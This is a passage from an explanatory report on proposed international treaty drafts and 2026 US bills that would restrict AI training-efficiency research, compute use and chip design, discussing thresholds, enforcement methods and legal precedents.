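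The draft therefore restricts research as well. An earlier version, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, covers any improvement to frontier training methods that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. The narrower 2025 draft restricts new training methods for general-purpose AI if they would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" that such systems need. It also restricts training methods that spread a run across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

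Whether the ban would cover the five cases depends on which version of the wording officials follow. Under the earlier version, all the efficiency gains would count, including Muon's 10 to 40 percent. Under the newer one, a reasonable official could decide that a 1.3-fold saving is not dramatic, and might hesitate over the Chinchilla correction's factor of two or three. But the drafters write in their notes to the article that the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which would make it as broad as the earlier version. Neither version defines how much a method must save or at what training budget officials should measure the saving, and when a method's savings vary with scale, the choice of budget decides whether it is legal.

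Under the draft, a technical body would class restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, and researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Research on why networks train might fit the controlled category. Each country would also set up a secure system for reporting and containing prohibited discoveries made by accident. A science AI's reviewers would have to plan for such accidents too.

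The draft also filters methods when they are used. Any run above $10^{22}$ FLOPs could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code. A leaked optimizer would then be useless on the largest, monitored clusters, but it would still help someone with a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, the most the draft allows outside monitored sites, would take about two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOPs. A threefold gain in efficiency would let the same chips match that run in about eight months.

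The drafters cite two US precedents for restricting knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose their own inventions. Whether the nuclear rule is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb.

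Enforcing limits on AI research would be harder than enforcing limits on chips. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Barnett concludes that only very tight limits on computation would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine limits with law. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, from whistleblowers to review of papers before publication. One is an automated reader of a company's code that outputs only findings about compliance. It could tell inspectors that the code contains a new training algorithm, for example, without showing them the algorithm. This filter on the form of an answer suits the task because inspectors need only the verdict. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on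 it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Two U.S. bills introduced in September 2026, both titled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause work on systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations until a new department had rules in place. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), which is one way to respond to efficiency gains without restricting research. The bills would also ban systems with certain warning traits, including recursive self-improvement, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). Lawfare warns that if competing companies agreed to pause development together, an American court might treat the pause as an illegal restriction of output. An agreement to withhold cheaper training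 methods could raise a similar question.

A science AI that studied training might be illegal under some of these proposals. Scher suggests that a treaty could prevent the development of AI that can automate AI research, for example by capping computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. An AI built to run and explain training experiments would almost certainly score too high. The 2025 draft lets its technical body exempt training runs for activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations. The science AI would need an exemption before it could produce findings to filter.
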